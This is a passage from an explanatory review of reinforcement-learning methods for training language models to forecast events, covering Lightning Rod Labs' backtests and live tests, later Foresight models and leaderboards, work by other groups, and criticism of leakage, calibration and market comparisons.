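The added cent may be too little for the bets that mattered most. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, measured the gap between the midpoint price and the best available offer on Polymarket in early 2026. Dubach gives two figures for the typical gap in mid-priced markets, about 2% and about 4% of the price. On a 50-cent share, that is one or two cents before fees. Each extra cent would take about $13 off the ensemble's profit. With two cents added per share, the ensemble would have made about $39, and with just over five cents added, it would have made nothing.

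Betting on thinly traded questions could cost much more. The test included any question with some trading, and a quoted price near 50% may mean only that few people had traded yet. At roughly 11 cents of profit per bet, earning $52 in the 40–60% range takes about 480 bets, well over a third of the test set. That share is surprisingly large, since Lightning Rod Labs says most Polymarket questions are priced very close to 0 or 1. Sports matches may account for many of the even-odds questions. If many of the others were thinly traded, the model was partly beating prices based on very little trading. In its later live test, the company required at least $1,000 of trading per question because, it said, prices on low-volume questions are less accurate.

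Each bet was also for only one share. A trader could probably buy one share at the best price offered, but would have to accept worse prices on the larger orders needed to make substantial money. The 12% return is therefore evidence that the forecasts contain information, but it doesn't estimate what a fund could earn.

Several questions may also depend on the same match, election or movement in the price of bitcoin, whereas the calculation about luck assumed that the questions were independent. If the bets came in groups of six that all won or lost together, the number of wins would typically vary by about 34 instead of 14, and 65 extra wins would no longer be convincing. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods for this reason. The paper's confidence intervals and p-values treat each question as a separate piece of evidence, so they probably make the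 results look more certain than they are.

Leakage is the hardest problem to rule out. Lightning Rod Labs argues that its backtests compare language models fairly, since a leak in a shared prompt is available to all of them. This is mostly right, but the trained model may have learned to use leaks better than the others. The published version describes the o3 check only for the test set, so training could have rewarded the model for trusting headlines that gave away the answer.

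Giving every model the same prompt doesn't make the comparison with the market any fairer, because market prices reflect only what traders knew at the time. All the models made money, even the untrained one, although none was as accurate as the market. They may all have extracted real information from the headlines, but leaks or out-of-date prices would also produce profits. Leaks are especially valuable for betting against a market because they help most on surprising outcomes. A hint that moves the forecast just to the right side of the price is enough to earn the full payout.

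Leakage probably does not account for all of the profit, though it could account for some. If the market was well calibrated, knowing the outcome of a randomly chosen test question would be worth about 30 cents on a one-share bet. For leakage alone to explain the 65 wins beyond what the prices implied, the ensemble would have needed the answers to about 215 questions, or one in six. That share is well below the 41% that El Lahib and colleagues found with full pages and only Google's date filter, but it seems high for headlines that o3 had already checked. Lightning Rod Labs acknowledged that even subtle leaks can distort the comparison with the market, and said this was why it tested a later model on questions that had not yet resolved.

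## Live tests and work by other groups

Lightning Rod Labs and several of its readers had noted the limits of backtests, so in July 2025 the company ran a live test on Polymarket. Leaks could not help the models because the events had not happened yet. The test used all 251 open questions that were due to resolve within a month, had at least $1,000 of trading and had a price between 5% and 95%. The models made all their forecasts on 25 July, without seeing the market prices, and the company collected the outcomes on 25 August.

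The company entered a new model, Foresight-32B, instead of the 14-billion-parameter model from the paper. Foresight-32B was made by applying reinforcement learning to Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The training set had fewer than 10,000 samples, almost 70% of them generated.

Training lowered the Brier score from 0.253 to 0.199. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and the market scored 0.170. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 19.2% to 6.0%. Foresight-32B beat the other language models in the test (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus) on both measures. It also made the largest profit under a selective betting rule, and o3 was the only other model to profit. The market was more accurate than every model in every category except sports, where Foresight-32B was the most accurate.

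This is better evidence than any backtest that the training improves forecasting skill, because a model that had only learned to rely on headlines containing the answer would have gained nothing here. But the test was small, with 251 questions all forecast on one day. If two models' forecasts typically differ by 15 percentage points, the standard error of the difference in their Brier scores is about 0.009, so a narrow lead could easily be luck. On so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 6% by chance, but the improvement from 19.2% is far too large to be due to chance.

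Better calibration probably accounts for more than half of the 0.054 improvement in the Brier score. If the forecasts in a bin differ from the observed frequency by some gap, their Brier score rises by the square of that gap. An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.192 therefore adds at least 0.037 to the score, while one of 0.060 may add as little as 0.004.

The live test provides little evidence about the 14B model because it was of Foresight-32B, which started from a different model, has more than twice as many parameters and was trained on a different mix of questions. The company does not say which algorithm it used to train Foresight-32B. The 14B model's narrow lead over o1 and its simulated profits still come only from backtests.

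### Training on questions written from the news

In January 2026, four Lightning Rod Labs employees described a version of the method that needs no prediction market (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026, *Future-as-Label*). They take a collection of news articles published up to a certain date and generate yes-or-no questions from it about what will happen next. A separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers the questions using later articles, and they discard any it can't answer with high confidence.

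They trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 such questions, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. The reward was the logarithmic score, and the algorithm compared four rollouts per question without dividing by the standard deviation. They tested the model on 500 questions generated in the same way and 293 that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus, all dated February 2025 or later.

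| Model | Metaculus: Brier | Metaculus: ECE | Generated: Brier | Generated: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained, median of seven answers | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

The trained model beat an untrained one from the same family with seven times as many parameters. It gave only one answer per question, so ensembling does not explain this result, though it might explain the one in the 2025 paper. The Metaculus result is the more persuasive of the two because people outside the company wrote the questions.

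The untrained model was a poor starting point, which helps explain why these gains look much larger than the 14B model's. Turtel and colleagues built test questions by the same procedure for their August 2026 comparison of scoring rules, and 28.5% of those questions resolved to yes. Answering 28.5% every time would score 0.204 on such a set. If the January questions had a similar mix, the trained model's 0.198 was barely better than that constant forecast, and the untrained model's 0.243 was much worse.

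The August experiment shows more clearly what the training changes. Training GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model, on the Brier score improved its score on 965 questions from 0.186 to 0.165. Both figures beat the constant forecast. In random pairs of one event that happened and one that did not, the model gave the event that happened a higher forecast 72.5% of the time before training and 75.1% afterwards, a modest gain in telling likely events from unlikely ones. The ECE roughly halved, and low probabilities became much more common. The training seems mainly to teach a model how confident to be, and in particular that most of the things people ask about don't happen.

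### Leaderboards and the company's later models

In spring 2026 Lightning Rod Labs announced that a later model, Foresight V3, had reached first place on Prophet Arena, ahead of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Prophet Arena is a live benchmark from the University of Chicago that adds 20 events a day from prediction markets and gives every model the same news (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-as-a-Prophet*). The results in that paper stop in October 2025, before Foresight V3 existed, so the first-place claim relies on the company's own report. The leaderboard also keeps changing, so the claim applies only to the time it was made.

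Prophet Arena gives models the current market prices, which the company's own live test did not. That makes a high rank harder to interpret, because a model can score well by staying close to the price. The operators of ForecastBench, another live benchmark, run their own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price, and the results can be used to judge how much it helps. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that these models score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Submitting the price unchanged would score 70.9. Prophet Arena publishes a market baseline, and beating it would be stronger evidence of skill than beating GPT-5.2, but the company's announcement compares Foresight V3 only with other models.

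The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) lists no Lightning Rod model among the leaders, although some entries are anonymous. A system from Cassi AI came first. It and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Cassi's system searches for news, combines forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. Specially training a small model is therefore not the only way to reach the top of the ranking, and may not be the best way.

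Markets remain hard to beat there too. Dominus compared 527 entries, including the superforecasters' median, with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The price was significantly more accurate than 442 of them. After correcting for the number of tests, no entry was demonstrably more accurate than the price, though Cassi's system came closest. The comparison puts forecasters at a slight disadvantage, since the price they had seen was ten days older.

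Lightning Rod Labs returned to backtesting for its next model, Foresight V4. The company gave several models the same context for heavily traded Polymarket questions that had resolved in the first quarter of 2026. Foresight V4 scored 0.1633, Foresight V3 0.1711, GPT-5.4 0.1783, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.1903 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.1927. The company, which sells Foresight, chose the questions, filtered them to "high-impact events" and did not say how many there were. It also left out the score of the market itself, which had beaten every model in the 2025 live test.

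The company excluded any model whose training data might contain the outcomes, so it tested Opus 4.6 and not a newer Claude. This rule is sound for a backtest, but it means that the claim on the company's research page that V4 "beats every frontier model tested" does not cover models released since. A live test could include the newest models without the risk that they had trained on the outcomes.

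### Other groups that trained on outcomes

Several groups outside the company have since used reinforcement learning to train models to forecast real events. None retrained the 14B model on the original questions, so their results are evidence about whether the general method works but do not replicate the paper's own numbers.

The closest parallel is an experiment by Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems. Scott Jeen and Matthew Aitchison described it in March 2026 in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. They trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 generated questions, using a Brier reward without division by the standard deviation. They tested it on a Metaculus tournament from the second quarter of 2025, using a logarithmic score that gives 0 for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. Training raised the model's score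 from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above Gemini 3 Pro's.

The dates of the training questions weaken this result. The questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, so some came from after the tournament. Research attached to a question from November 2025 could easily include the outcome of an event in May. Mantic's model may therefore have gained some of its seven points from knowledge of the test period. Turtel and coauthors ruled this out in the 2025 paper through their choice of test dates.

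Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, extended the approach to questions with no fixed list of answers, where the model must, for example, name the winner of an election. They used a stored collection of daily news articles both to generate the questions and to provide background, which avoids the hazards of a live search engine. In the workshop version, they report that their 8-billion-parameter model matched GPT-OSS-120B.

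*Curating the Future* (2026), a later version, reports that training directly on the generated questions made the model worse and that the questions became useful only after careful selection. This may help explain why 100,000 generated questions helped the ReMax model so little in the 2025 paper.

Only one of these groups trained on questions that were still open. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters 500 new questions every evening about events due to resolve the next day. Each model had to search the web at least once before answering. A day later the system looked up the outcomes, discarded the questions that still had no answer (about a third), and updated the models with a Brier reward. Over eight days, accuracy, Brier score and ECE generally improved for all three.

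No information from the future could leak into this training. However, the models could look up betting odds, which Han and colleagues acknowledge could give the models a substantial advantage. The models may have partly learned to find a market price and repeat it.

Thinking Machines, which rents out infrastructure for training models, has turned the method into a recipe that customers can run. *Forecasting with RL*, a guide to the company's Tinker service, cites the 2025 paper for the set-up. The company trained models with a Brier reward on 1,024 past questions from Prophet Arena, with the market prices removed. On 256 later questions, the Brier score of Qwen3.8-27B improved from 0.200 to 0.171, and that of GLM-5.3 from 0.205 to 0.153. A constant forecast at the training questions' base rate scored 0.229. Scores fluctuated between checkpoints by up to 0.02 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.036 for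 GLM-5.3, so the final figures are imprecise. Qwen3.8's developer has not confirmed the model's knowledge cutoff, and its original training data may have included some outcomes.

### Two failures

Amit Levy got much worse results in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), an Oxford thesis first completed in October 2025. Levy trained models on the outcomes of questions from Manifold and Metaculus, and they ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy says Turtel and colleagues' results are weaker than what larger models can achieve, and blames the use of outcomes as the training signal.

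To isolate the effect of chance, Levy took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a probability, so an answer of 30 became a 30% chance of a yes. Models rewarded against the true number got about 75% of problems right. Models rewarded only for correct formatting got about 67.5%. Models rewarded against a single random yes or no got about 65%, so the noisy reward was apparently worse than one with no information about the answer.

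Levy then used the current prices of 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions as the training target, and a model with only 1.5 billion parameters came closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. This shows that prices are easier to learn from, but not that they produce better forecasts of events, because Levy scored the models by their agreement with the market. A model trained to imitate prices also has no obvious way to improve on them.

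The failed attempts to train on outcomes have at least two other possible causes. The mathematics experiment used only about 512 examples, too few for luck to average out. Levy also kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which distorts training when outcomes are random. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets this choice and says it weakens the outcome-based results. The 14B model's improvement after 10,000 questions is evidence that training on outcomes can work with enough data.

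The other failure involved American football. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained models to estimate each team's chance of winning during NFL games and found that rewarding them on the game's actual result failed. This may be an unusually hard case, since every play in a game shares one final result, so thousands of forecasts cover far fewer independent outcomes. Even so, a proper scoring rule evidently does not guarantee good calibration in practice.

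### Reception and criticism

The 2025 paper was reviewed on the public site OpenReview before the journal accepted it. Xu, Tang and colleagues write in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, an August 2026 survey, that the paper's result suggests but does not establish that reward design can partly make up for a model's smaller size. They also decline to rank systems across papers, because an audit of 12 benchmark papers found large gaps in what researchers disclose.

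In a July 2025 position paper, *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues call the results in the first version of Turtel and colleagues' paper "noteworthy" and cite them as a reason to attempt training on a much larger scale. But they worry that training on outcomes pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100%, which they regard as a likely sign that a model is not searching and reasoning properly. Turtel and colleagues' results suggest a different cause, because most of the extreme forecasts disappeared when they removed the division by the standard deviation, which did not change how the model got its information.

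Lee and colleagues argue, more usefully, that the better training signal depends on how many similar events a model sees. When there are few, as with presidential elections, a market price is a better guide to the true probability than a single yes-or-no outcome. Outcomes become the better guide as similar events accumulate, because the effect of chance averages out while the market's errors remain. This would reconcile Levy's results with those of Turtel and colleagues. Lee and colleagues suggest combining the two signals.

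They also write that Exa.ai, the search service that supplied the headlines, prevents information leakage. Turtel and colleagues did not rely on that in the published version, so they added the o3 check.

Han and colleagues object that the 14B model reads a fixed prompt and so never learns to look for information. They are right about the method, and Mantic's experiment suggests that the information matters a lot. Without the company's research and forecasting tools, gpt-oss-120b gained three points from training instead of seven, and never reached the score that the untrained model achieved with the tools. It is less clear whether training the search itself helps, because Han and colleagues trained searching and forecasting together and did not measure them separately. Only 10,000 of the 14B model's 110,000 training questions came from Polymarket, although Han and colleagues describe the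 whole set as resolved Polymarket events.
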